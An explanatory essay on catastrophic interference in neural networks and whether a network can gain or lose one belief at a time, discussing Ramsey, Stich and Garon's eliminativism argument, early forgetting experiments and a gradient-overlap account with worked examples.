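# Catastrophic interference and whether a network can gain or lose one belief at a time

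## What does it mean to gain or lose one belief at a time?

Catastrophic interference is the abrupt loss of earlier learning that can follow when an artificial neural network learns something new. Psychologists described it in small networks in 1989, and engineers, who mostly call it catastrophic forgetting, still have to work around it when they update a trained system. It also matters to the philosophy of mind, because people ordinarily talk as if a person could gain or lose one belief and otherwise stay the same. A network stores what it has learned in one shared set of numbers. If changing those numbers to add or remove one fact disturbs the rest of what it has learned, it is hard to see how a network could have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

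The best-known argument along these lines came from the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990). In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argued that networks of a certain sort contain nothing that matches the common-sense idea of a belief. They concluded that if human memory works as those networks do, nobody has ever had a belief.

### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

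Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane (that one has a head, that the mug is on the desk), and a person thinks about very few of them at any moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He seldom thinks about this, but he believes it the whole time. This lasting belief is a standing belief, and an episode in which he entertains it is an occurrent thought. On a common picture of memory, the standing belief is a stored representation, and the occurrent thought occurs when he retrieves it.

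Standing beliefs are hard to count. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. She is unlikely to keep a separate record of each. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually say that she stores one and can quickly derive the others. The usual word for the derivable beliefs is "tacit", as in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. So even a mind that kept each stored belief in a separate record would lose other beliefs if it lost the one about eight planets.

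Eliminativism is the view that propositional attitudes, the stances people take toward propositions, do not exist. These include beliefs, desires and hopes. The view sounds mad at first, and Ramsey and colleagues defend its intelligibility with examples from the history of science. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody infers that the planets they talked about were unreal. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, had never existed, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough to count as the same thing under a better description. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case and that the verdict is a judgment call. Their argument therefore needs an account of what a belief would have to be like, and a reason to think that nothing in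 a network is enough like that to count as one.

### How a network holds what it has learned

These networks belong to connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain mental abilities with simplified models of nerve cells and their connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the simplest design, which has three layers of units. Input units carry numbers that encode a question, output units carry the answer, and the hidden units between them encode neither. The design is called "feed-forward" because activity flows only from input to output.

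Every connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A negative weight makes the sending unit suppress the receiving one. To find its own level of activity, a receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (its bias), and passes the total through a function f that commonly squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

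activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

All the units compute much the same function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. The standard way to set them is to start with random values and correct errors by backpropagation. The trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. The trainer then repeats this with more examples, often for many thousands of rounds.

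Networks that learn their weights by error correction tend to store facts in a distributed way. Each fact depends on many weights, and those weights also help encode other facts. Nothing in this procedure assigns a fact its own location. In some other connectionist models, facts do have their own locations. One unit stands for dogs, another for fur, and a strong connection between them represents the fact that dogs have fur.

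The distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs carries over naturally to networks. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan (1995) proposed that a network's connection strengths and learning history might explain its standing beliefs, and its current pattern of hidden activity its occurrent ones. The weights persist even when the network is idle, while a pattern of activation lasts only as long as the input that produced it, so the dispute about gaining and losing beliefs is about weights.

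### Henry's keys

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for a set of claims that they think everyone implicitly makes when explaining what people do. The first is that beliefs have meaning, and that their effects depend on what they mean. For example, someone who thinks that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow in the mountains, will typically expect the train to be late. The second is that beliefs cause other beliefs and eventually behaviour. The third is that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that they are distinct states that can appear, disappear and have effects separately.

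Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. The story may be odd, but it makes perfect sense, and their argument requires only that. It also makes sense to say that Henry, when told where the keys are, gains that belief while his other beliefs stay the same. Because the claim is only that beliefs can change one at a time, it would still hold if people's beliefs usually changed in groups.

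The claim that people can gain or lose one belief at a time has two qualifications. First, a belief may presuppose many others. Nobody could come to believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, so the claim concerns people who already have that background. Second, gaining one belief often leads to more. Once Henry is told that his keys are in the refrigerator, he may conclude that they are not in the ignition or in his jacket pocket. But he may not draw these conclusions, and Ramsey and colleagues think it entirely possible for a man to have believed for a long time that his keys are in the refrigerator and still go on hunting for them in the bedroom.

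Egan goes further and doubts that anyone can gain or lose exactly one belief. In her example, Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone. He has therefore also forgotten that he unplugged something, and that nobody can currently reach him by telephone, which we ordinarily count as different beliefs. She still accepts the requirement that beliefs can be gained or lost individually, as long as it allows closely related beliefs to come and go together. That amendment seems right.

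When someone gains or loses a belief, their other beliefs might change in two ways. Some changes follow by inference. When Henry learns that his keys are in the refrigerator, he stops thinking they are in his jacket because they can't be in both places. The requirement allows any number of such changes. Other changes affect unrelated beliefs. If Henry heard about the refrigerator and stopped believing that his sister lives in Leeds, no reasoning would connect the two. This kind of change is interference, and it counts against the claim that his beliefs can change independently.

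The number of beliefs that change is thus a poor guide to whether the requirement is met. Someone who learns that a mountain is farther north than she thought will immediately revise her beliefs about its distance from the coast and the route from it to the oasis. Some philosophers take this as a sign that beliefs are structured like a map, on which moving one item automatically changes its relation to all the others. Those who think beliefs are stored like sentences have to explain the revisions by inference instead. On either view, the changes are to relevant beliefs, and the requirement permits them. The requirement is also neutral in the dispute, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over whether all of a person's beliefs form a single web or are divided into separate fragments, in which case updating one belief need not change even those logically related to it.

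The line between inference and interference is unclear in two places. One involves holism about meaning, the view that the content of each belief depends on a broad range of related ones. Suppose Ani thinks whales are fish. A holist will say that her belief that salmon are fish differs subtly in content from that of someone who knows whales aren't fish, and that it will change when she finds out about whales. For a thoroughgoing holist, hardly any change leaves the related beliefs exactly as they were. Henry's case then needs a looser standard of sameness, the one people ordinarily use when they say that two friends believe the same thing about salmon.

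The other is generalisation. A child who learns that robins build nests may then expect sparrows to build them too. The child has not deduced this, but it would be harsh to call the new expectation damage. Networks also extend what they learn to similar cases all the time, sometimes sensibly and sometimes not, and no sharp boundary separates a reasonable guess from an unwanted side effect. The damage is clear when a system learns one thing and loses correct answers to questions on which the new information is no evidence.

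### Networks A and B

Older models of memory meet the requirement easily. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of a semantic network, a type of model that the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed. Each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. The modeller can make the model forget one proposition by deleting that node and its links, without changing anything else. The modeller can also tell which propositions any particular search activated. For example, a search might end without reaching the proposition that cats have paws.

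They compare this with a small network they built, Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers. Each input encodes a simple sentence, with eight binary digits for the subject and eight for the predicate. The code for dogs is 11000011, for cats 11001100 and for fish 11110000. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". The training set held 16 propositions, ten true and six false. A dash in the table marks a combination that was not in the training set.

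| Predicate | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

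Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, neither of which was in its training set.

Network A has, in a plain sense, stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stands for "Dogs have fur" as a node does in the semantic network. Each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units together, and each of these helps to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped cause a given answer.

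They make the same point with a second network, B, which they trained just as they had trained A but with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". Adding that proposition to a semantic network would add one node. The differences between A and B are, in their words, "many and widespread", and do not correspond to the one proposition that B has and A lacks. Further networks trained on a few more or fewer propositions will differ from one another as much as A and B do. All of them store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no distinguishing feature that can be described in terms of units and weights. Psychologists who generalise about people who remember a given fact treat those people as a natural kind, but the networks that store a given fact are not a natural kind for someone building networks.

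The argument concludes that eliminativism is true if a certain kind of network gives the best account of human belief and memory. Networks of this kind have widely distributed storage, and their individual hidden units can't easily be interpreted as symbols. Their builders must also offer them as theories of cognition itself, competing with semantic networks, rather than as accounts of the machinery underlying some more traditional kind of memory. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that such models are right, because they thought it was too early to tell. They even expected the argument to please connectionism's critics, who could reason that people plainly do have beliefs, so the models must be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey went further in 2007 and argued that such models do not really involve inner representations of any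 kind, including beliefs.

The argument relies on Henry's example, but nothing in it corresponds to his nap. Network B is a separate network that learned 17 propositions together, not Network A after further training. Training ordinarily starts from random weights, so even two networks that learn the same 16 propositions can end up with different weights throughout. We can therefore learn little from widespread differences between A and B about the effect of the seventeenth proposition. To find out whether A could gain one belief at a time, someone would have to teach the trained network that fish have eggs, then retest it on the other 16 propositions. Ramsey and colleagues report no such test, and they do not cite the interference experiments, the first of which had appeared the year before. They come closest when they discuss a critic's objection that Henry needs no massive retraining to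 learn where his keys are, but they set it aside, saying that their thesis is only conditional.

The codes in the table are enough to settle part of the question. The first two digits of the predicate are 0 in every case except eggs, so the two corresponding input units are at zero for all 16 of A's propositions, and the weights leading out of them have no effect. Resetting the four weights from one of those units to the hidden units therefore cannot change A's responses to the 16 old propositions. The four values can be chosen so that "Fish have eggs" produces exactly the same hidden activity as "Fish have scales", which A already classifies as true. A's output will then be the same for both propositions. Network A can thus gain this belief and keep every other answer it learned, with a change to four of its 68 weights.

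This change is somewhat contrived, because it depends on a quirk in the coding that lets the new fact be stored almost separately from the others. Training on "Fish have eggs" alone by backpropagation would change more than those four weights. It would also shift the weights leading from the units that encode fish, the biases, and the weights into the output unit, and A's old answers depend on all of these. It would take an experiment to find out whether they would shift far enough to spoil any answer. Still, the case separates two questions that the comparison of A with B does not: whether some change to the weights would add a single belief, and whether the network's way of learning would find that change.

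How much the second question matters for human minds depends on what a network is supposed to model. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994), a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, distinguishes two interpretations. On the modest one, the trained network resembles the way people do something, such as recognising a pattern, and training is just a convenient way to program it. On the stronger, "developmentally realistic" one, the training also resembles the way people learn. Stich was sceptical of the stronger interpretation, partly because backpropagation is a poor match for both psychology and neurology. Under the modest interpretation, A and B model two minds after learning, and damage during training might be only a fault of the programming method. Using interference as evidence about human belief therefore requires something closer to the stronger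 interpretation.

### Three readings of "functionally discrete"

The gap between Henry and the networks is easy to miss because "functionally discrete" can mean at least three things, and Ramsey and colleagues shift between these meanings. One is independent change, which means that one belief can come or go while unrelated beliefs stay as they were. Henry's nap illustrates this meaning, and Egan also reads the phrase this way. Another is separate storage, which means that each belief has its own identifiable part or feature of the system. The complaint that no part of Network A stands for "Dogs have fur" is about separate storage.

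Two more of their examples illustrate a further idea, separate causal role. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and she also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. She goes to the office. Either desire, with its matching belief, could have led her to go, and on the common-sense view there is a fact about which of them did, or whether both did. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He might have based this inference on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. A belief he has held for years may have played no part in it. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994)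 replied to the 1990 argument on this reading, which holds that if the same units and connections encode many representations, then whenever one of them is active, all of them are. They offered a network as a counterexample.

Items can change independently even when they are not stored separately. Suppose a device has to remember two numbers, x and y, and has two registers, one holding their sum and the other their difference. Each register helps encode both numbers. Adding 3 to both registers raises x by 3 and leaves y unchanged, but changing only one register makes both numbers wrong. With shared storage, independent change requires an update that adjusts the shared parts together in the right way.

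It is just as easy to construct a case of separate storage without independent change. On a full bookshelf, every book has its own place, but pushing a new one in at the left end drops another off the right. Independent change also doesn't guarantee separate causal roles. A system might let its owner add and remove beliefs one by one, yet use all of them every time it drew a conclusion, in which case Clouseau's question about the hotel and the train would have no answer.

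Catastrophic interference bears most directly on independent change. An interference experiment closely resembles Henry's case: researchers teach the network something new, then test whether it still gives the old answers to unrelated questions. The evidence about separate storage is less direct. Widespread damage suggests that facts share weights, but the two registers show that sharing need not cause damage, and the bookshelf shows that damage can occur without sharing. The loss of old answers is almost no evidence about separate causal role. If a network forgot everything it knew about hotels when it learned something about trains, that would not reveal whether it had used its beliefs about hotels or its beliefs about trains in an inference the day before.

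## What happened when early networks were taught new facts after old ones?

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2, and checked whether it could still add 1. Soon it could not do any of the old sums. When Ramsey and colleagues later studied Network A, they did not run a similar experiment by retraining it on "Fish have eggs".

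Modellers already knew that new training disturbs old learning, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that people sometimes described the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. Standard training would have hidden it, because modellers usually made all the examples available from the start and drew on the whole set until the network had learned them all.

### The addition experiment

In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Twelve input units encoded the first number, twelve encoded the second, and the remaining four encoded the operation, since the network could also learn multiplication. Twelve output units gave the tens digit of the answer, and the other twelve gave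 the last digit.

Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve. 0 used the first to the third, 1 used the second to the fourth, and so on up to 9, which used the tenth to the twelfth, so digits close in value had similar codes. For example, 6 and 7 shared two active units, 6 and 8 shared one, and 6 and 9 shared none. The target was 0.9 for an output unit that should be on and 0.1 for one that should be off.

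McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network by backpropagation on the 17 sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 9 and from 2 + 1 to 9 + 1. They continued until every output was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the sums with a 1. (Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, are in both sets. Hetherington and Seidenberg removed the overlap in their replication, which left 16 sums in each set.) The table shows the share of the sums with a 1 that the network still got right, with a dash where there is no figure.

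| Passes through the twos | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 30% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | – |
| 15 | 0% | – |
| 40 | – | 12.5% |

The two experiments' results were close for the first five passes and then diverged. McCloskey and Cohen's network had forgotten all the old sums by the fifteenth pass, while the rebuilt one still answered an average of two out of 16 correctly after the fortieth.

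Learning that 2 + 5 is 7 gives no reason to doubt that 1 + 5 is 6, so inference cannot explain these losses. The network also had enough capacity for both sets of facts. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the addition problems together from the start, the same design learned them all, so some setting of its 2,600 weights holds both the ones and the twos. Training on the twos alone did not lead to such a setting. The losses therefore came from how the network learned, but this result does not show whether a better procedure could have added the twos to weights that already held the ones.

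### Word pairs and recognition

McCloskey and Cohen based their second experiment on a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. Volunteers in that study learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list only gradually. In the network version, one group of input units encoded the syllable and another encoded which list to recall from. The two lists therefore did not contradict each other, and a network could in principle store both.

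The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second, so the new answers did not simply replace the old ones.

McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the forgetting by changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate (the size of the correction after each error) and the target values, giving the network extra practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the forgetting enough to make it resemble human forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units in the arithmetic network.

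People usually find recognition easier than recall, so networks might also do better at it. Ratcliff (1990) tested this in *Connectionist models of recognition memory* with networks based on the encoder model, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. A network counts as recognising a pattern if it reproduces it well. Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence, as volunteers study them in a memory experiment, and then tested whether the networks could distinguish those items from new ones.

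Ratcliff found that the networks quickly forgot even well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell old items from new also did not reliably improve with further study, but either fell or changed direction along the way. This second problem is in some ways stranger, because it involves the effect of more learning on a memory as well as the effect of later learning on earlier memories. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that had already learned other material and one with added information about context, but none solved the problems.

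Hetherington and Seidenberg, who had seen the work in manuscript, called it impressive but doubted how far it extends. They suspected that most learning is unlike a typical recognition experiment, which presents simple, unrelated items quickly and in strict order, leaving little chance to rehearse them. This is a fair point about arithmetic and reading, but it is less persuasive about beliefs such as Henry's, which people often pick up once, quickly and in no useful order.

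### What counts as a wrong answer

Later descriptions of these experiments often say that a network had forgotten an item unless every output was within 0.5 of its target. But Hetherington and Seidenberg say that McCloskey and Cohen compared the network's output with the pattern for each possible answer, and counted a sum as correct if the right answer fitted best. Hetherington and Seidenberg are probably right, because they used this "best match" rule themselves and their early figures are very close to the original ones.

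Both rules score an answer as either right or wrong, so modest damage can look total. Under the strict rule, if each of 24 outputs independently had a 95% chance of landing on the correct side, the whole answer would be right only 29% of the time. The best-match rule tolerates a general blurring of the output, but its result can depend on just two units. The patterns for 6 and 7 are identical except that each has one active unit the other lacks. If the correct answer is 6 but 7's unit is more active than 6's unit, the network's answer counts as 7, even if the other 22 outputs are perfect.

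Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore also reported a graded measure, the squared difference between each output and its target, summed over all outputs. For the ones, the average rose from 0.038 to 0.734 after a single pass through the twos, and to 1.41 after five. A completely reversed output, 0.1 where it should be 0.9, adds 0.64. Answering 7 instead of 6 reverses two outputs and adds 1.28, so an error of 1.41 might mean the network was typically off by about one.

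It might also mean that the outputs carry no information about the last digit, which would be much worse. A network that always got the tens digit right but left all twelve outputs for the last digit at 0.3, whatever the sum, would have an error of 1.44. Neither the graded measure nor the percentages can distinguish this from a near miss.

### Savings

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way around this problem by measuring how quickly people relearn what they seem to have forgotten. If they relearn it faster than they would learn it for the first time, the time saved, known as savings, suggests that part of the original memory survived. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this idea to the arithmetic network. If training on the twos had erased the ones, the network should take as long to relearn the ones as to learn sums it had never seen.

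They trained the network on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for another 40, after which it got about one in eight of the ones right. Then they trained it on a mixture of 30 sums, some from the ones and the rest new sums containing a 3 (the threes). Over the first 25 passes, the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. To check that the threes were not just harder, they trained the network on the same mixture from scratch and found no significant difference between the two groups. So the weights had kept something useful for the ones in particular.

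Recovery was also fast. The network went from 12.5% of the ones correct to 86.3% in three passes, and to 97.5% in five. These figures are weaker evidence of savings than they look, because the network did about as well on the threes over the same five passes. Much of the early recovery must come from something that helped with both sets, perhaps weights that already suited the number code and addition in general. Only the smaller advantage that the ones showed over the longer stretch is specific to them.

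Hetherington and Seidenberg measured savings, or how much faster a network relearns old material, for a whole set of sums. A set can be quicker to relearn even if no single sum survived intact, so their result doesn't show that the network kept any particular belief. A network that answers 1 + 5 wrongly, but would learn the right answer a little faster than an untrained network, has kept some trace of its training, but it would be a stretch to say that it still believes 1 + 5 is 6.

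Researchers nevertheless adopted the time a network took to relearn old material as a measure of how much it had really forgotten. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's report on a workshop held a few years later, notes that all the speakers used this measure.

### Phasing in the new sums

Hetherington and Seidenberg mainly objected that nobody teaches children arithmetic the way McCloskey and Cohen taught their network. Schoolbooks put easier sums first, but practice sheets mix new problems with problems from earlier lessons. Children don't drill all the sums involving one, drop them, and then move on to sums involving two. If forgotten sums come back quickly, a few reminders might be enough to keep them.

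They tested this with sets of 13 sums and five stages of training, each ten passes long. In each pass of the first stage, the network went through the ones twice. The second stage added one run through the twos to each pass. The third and fourth stages added the threes and fours and cut the ones to a single run per pass. The fifth stage dropped the ones and covered only the twos, threes, fours and fives.

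Performance on the ones dropped slightly with each new set but recovered quickly, and by the fourth stage the drop was noticeably smaller. After removing the ones from training, Hetherington and Seidenberg continued with the final mixture for 35 passes, or 2,730 presentations of other sums, and the network still got an average of 11.8 of the 13 ones right. Under the original procedure, the network had lost nearly half of the ones after a single pass through the twos.

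Hetherington and Seidenberg describe their changes to the procedure as slight. Their experiment is a good correction to McCloskey and Cohen's claims about how children learn, and it shows that the severity of the forgetting depends heavily on the training schedule. But the network kept practising the ones for 30 passes while it learned other things. Someone who tells Henry that his keys are in the refrigerator doesn't also have to remind him that his sister lives in Leeds. A network that keeps its old beliefs only because a trainer first spent a long time going over them alongside the new beliefs does not meet the requirement in the way Henry does.

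### Teaching a single new item

The arithmetic experiments replace one whole set of sums with another, which limits what they can show about gaining one belief. During the first pass through the twos, the original network was trained on 17 different sums and lost about seven of the ones. These figures don't show that each new belief displaces less than half an old one, because a single presentation is not enough to teach a sum. A network learning just one sum would need many corrections, all pushing the weights toward the same answer, and the damage could be smaller or larger than in the original experiment. McCloskey and Cohen also did not try to make the network lose one chosen sum and keep the rest, which is what happens to Henry during his nap.

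Hetherington and Seidenberg report a small, single-item test of a model of reading aloud. The model had been trained on 2,897 one-syllable words for 250 passes and could pronounce "tint". They then trained it 20 times on "pint" alone, which looks like "tint" but doesn't rhyme with it. The error on "tint" went up, but two more presentations of "tint" brought it below its level before the "pint" training.

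This damage is shallow, which fits their view that reminders take little effort. But we would expect "pint" to disturb "tint", and one word is a small sample of nearly three thousand. They would have had to test words that look nothing like "pint" to find out whether the model had learned it and otherwise stayed the same.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, tested a case closer to Henry's and got a much worse result. French taught a tiny network, with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units, eleven associations between patterns. He then taught it one new association by itself and tested it on one of the original eleven. At least one of the eight outputs was almost always off by more than 0.95, close to the maximum possible error. The average error across all eight outputs was above 0.5, about what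 guessing would produce. French attributed the damage to overlap between the patterns of hidden activity for different items.

Relearning the old association was also slow, taking an average of 330 training cycles over 20 runs. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the true average may be higher. Restoring "tint" took only two presentations, which suggests that forgetting in these networks is not always shallow. According to French, extra training beforehand would not have helped much, because a network forgets an association as quickly after 1,000 rounds of training as after 100.

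French doesn't report how long the same network would have needed to learn a comparable association for the first time, so we can't tell from the 330 cycles whether the old association left a trace that made relearning faster. French also says that a single new input can completely disrupt everything a network has learned. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because each run tested only one of the eleven old associations, and the other ten may have been disrupted more or less.

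## Why does learning one fact change a network's other answers?

A short calculation supports a more general version of French's idea that overlap causes interference. Backpropagation corrects one answer by adjusting the weights that answer depends on, which also changes every other answer that depends on those weights.

### The overlap formula

Suppose a network answers each question with a single number. Write yᵢ for its answer to fact i and tᵢ for the right answer. The gradient of yᵢ, written gᵢ, is a list with one entry for every weight (counting biases as weights). Each entry is the rate at which the answer to fact i changes as that weight increases. A training step on fact i moves every weight in proportion to its entry:

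change in weights = η × (tᵢ − yᵢ) × gᵢ

To find the effect on another fact, j, multiply the change in each weight by the matching entry in gⱼ and add up the results:

change in yⱼ ≈ η × (tᵢ − yᵢ) × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The error, tᵢ − yᵢ, is zero if the network already has fact i right, and then the step changes nothing. The last term, the overlap of the two gradients, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the overlap is positive, the answer to fact j moves in the same direction as the answer to fact i. If it is negative, the answer to fact j moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, that answer does not change. The formula does not include the right answer to fact j, so a step that teaches fact i can make the answer to fact j worse as easily as better.

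The formula is approximate because it treats the gradients as constant during the step. It holds "to first order", meaning its error shrinks with the square of the step size and hardly matters when the step is small.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version for networks that assign probabilities to several possible answers. It has one more factor, which adjusts for the network's current probabilities because they must sum to one. In Ren's example, a network that classifies handwritten digits took one large training step on an image of a 4. The step made the network more likely to label both that image and an image of a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed its predictions for an image of a 0. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) uses the same kind of overlap to explain forgetting between whole tasks.

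### A network with two weights

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network with two weights and no hidden units. Each fact has a key, a pair of numbers that encodes the question. The network multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the two products to get its answer.

Let the key for fact 1 be (1, 0) and the key for fact 2 be (0.6, 0.8). With weights (1, 0), the network's answer to fact 1 is 1, which is right. Its answer to fact 2 is 0.6, but the right answer is −1, so the error is −1.6. In a network this simple, the gradient of an answer is the key, so the overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

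A full correction, with a learning rate of 1, adds −1.6 times the key for fact 2 to the weights. This makes the answer to fact 2 exactly right, but it also changes the answer to fact 1 by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96.

| | Weights | Answer to fact 1 | Answer to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on fact 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After one full correction | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| A setting that fits both facts | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

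The network could store both facts, as the last row shows. It could have reached that setting by changing only the second weight, which does not affect the answer to fact 1. But that change has length 2, and backpropagation made a change of length 1.6, the shortest that fully corrects fact 2. The learning rule makes the most direct correction for the fact in training, and nothing in it protects fact 1. The rule therefore caused the loss, as it did when McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its old sums.

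Alternating between the facts solves the problem. Another full correction on fact 1 gives weights (1, −1.28), which disturbs fact 2 again, but less than before. Each further round removes 64% of the remaining error, and the weights converge to (1, −2).

Any third fact's key is a combination of the first two keys, so its answer follows from theirs. For example, the key (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the key for fact 2 minus 0.75 times the key for fact 1. If the answer is 1 for fact 1 and −1 for fact 2, the answer for (0, 1) has to be 1.25 × (−1) − 0.75 × 1 = −2. If the right answer is anything else, no learning rule can store all three facts, because the network lacks the capacity.

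### Counting the room in Network A

The same kind of count works for larger networks if the changes are small. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and 16 trained propositions. To keep one answer fixed to first order, the changes to those numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry in that answer's gradient, must add up to zero. Keeping all 16 answers fixed imposes 16 such conditions, which leaves at least 57 independent ways to change the network. Some of these changes will alter a seventeenth answer unless its gradient is a linear combination of the other 16.

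The figure of 73 overstates how many weights and biases act independently, because the input codes are repetitive. Ramsey and colleagues built the training set from three subjects and seven predicates, and the predicate codes are all combinations of the same three pairs of digits. The inputs therefore vary in only six independent ways, so the 17 numbers that feed each hidden unit (16 weights and a bias) are equivalent to six independent ones. Four hidden units with six each, plus four weights and a bias at the output, give 29 independent numbers, which is still more than the 17 answers to be controlled (the 16 trained answers and one more). So a small change to the weights and biases can usually alter one further answer while keeping the trained answers fixed to first order, even though no part of Network A stores that answer by itself.

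Exceptions can occur when a unit is saturated, meaning its activity is so close to 0 or 1 that changing its input makes almost no difference. The weights leading into a saturated unit contribute little to the count. "Dogs have fur" did not saturate any of the four hidden units, which were at 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent of full activity, but other propositions might.

Changing an answer from true to false is also more than a small change. The gradients shift as the weights move, so a direction that was harmless at the start can become harmful. Recalculating the direction after every small step might well work, but the count does not guarantee it.

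Finally, untrained answers may change even if the 16 trained answers stay fixed. These include "Cats have legs", which Network A got right without training, and the other four combinations of subject and predicate missing from the training set. If these five matter too, there are 21 answers to control, which is still fewer than 29.

Backpropagation changes the weights to reduce the error on the proposition being trained, without taking into account the effect on other answers. With the usual S-shaped activation function, every pair of propositions in Network A has a positive overlap. The overlap is a sum with no negative terms, because the inputs are all 0 or 1, the hidden activities lie between 0 and 1, and the sum uses the square of each weight from a hidden unit to the output. If Ramsey and colleagues had trained Network A on "Fish have eggs" alone, in small steps, every step would have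 pushed all 16 old answers toward "true".

That would have been fine for the ten true propositions but bad for the six false ones. "Fish have legs" and "Fish have fleas" would probably have been affected most, because each shares five active input units with "Fish have eggs", whereas "Dogs have scales" shares only two. The output unit reduces the effect somewhat, since it is only about a third as sensitive at an output of 0.1 as at 0.5. An experiment would still be needed to tell whether any false proposition would end up classified as true.

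### Larger changes and "weight cliffs"

Another way to picture catastrophic interference is as movement across a landscape where each position is a possible setting of the network's weights. Learning a set of facts moves the network to a position where it answers them well, and learning more facts moves it somewhere else. If the ground were smooth, a short move would do little harm, so the severity of the forgetting suggested that there are "weight cliffs", where even a short move ruins earlier learning.

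The usual evidence for cliffs is an experiment by Kolen and Pollack, who trained a network with nine weights and biases to switch its output on when exactly one of its two inputs was on. They varied two of the nine starting values and found that starting points very close together could need very different amounts of training. This shows how starting weights affect the speed of learning, but a cliff is supposed to be a place where a trained network's answers suddenly fail. Interference also doesn't require cliffs, since the two-weight network loses fact 1 even though its answers change at constant rates.

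In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far a first-order description holds in language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on new facts and tracked 64 old ones. For each old fact, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. They counted the fact as forgotten if the margin fell below zero.

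The researchers nudged the weights, recorded how the margins responded, and used the results to predict the effects of other small nudges. The predicted and actual effects had correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But the same approach failed five times in a row at predicting which facts a model would forget over a whole training run. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the method. This is hard to reconcile with the fact being lost suddenly near the starting weights. A first-order formula that is accurate for small changes can also be useless for predicting forgetting, because the gradients have changed by the time a fact is lost.

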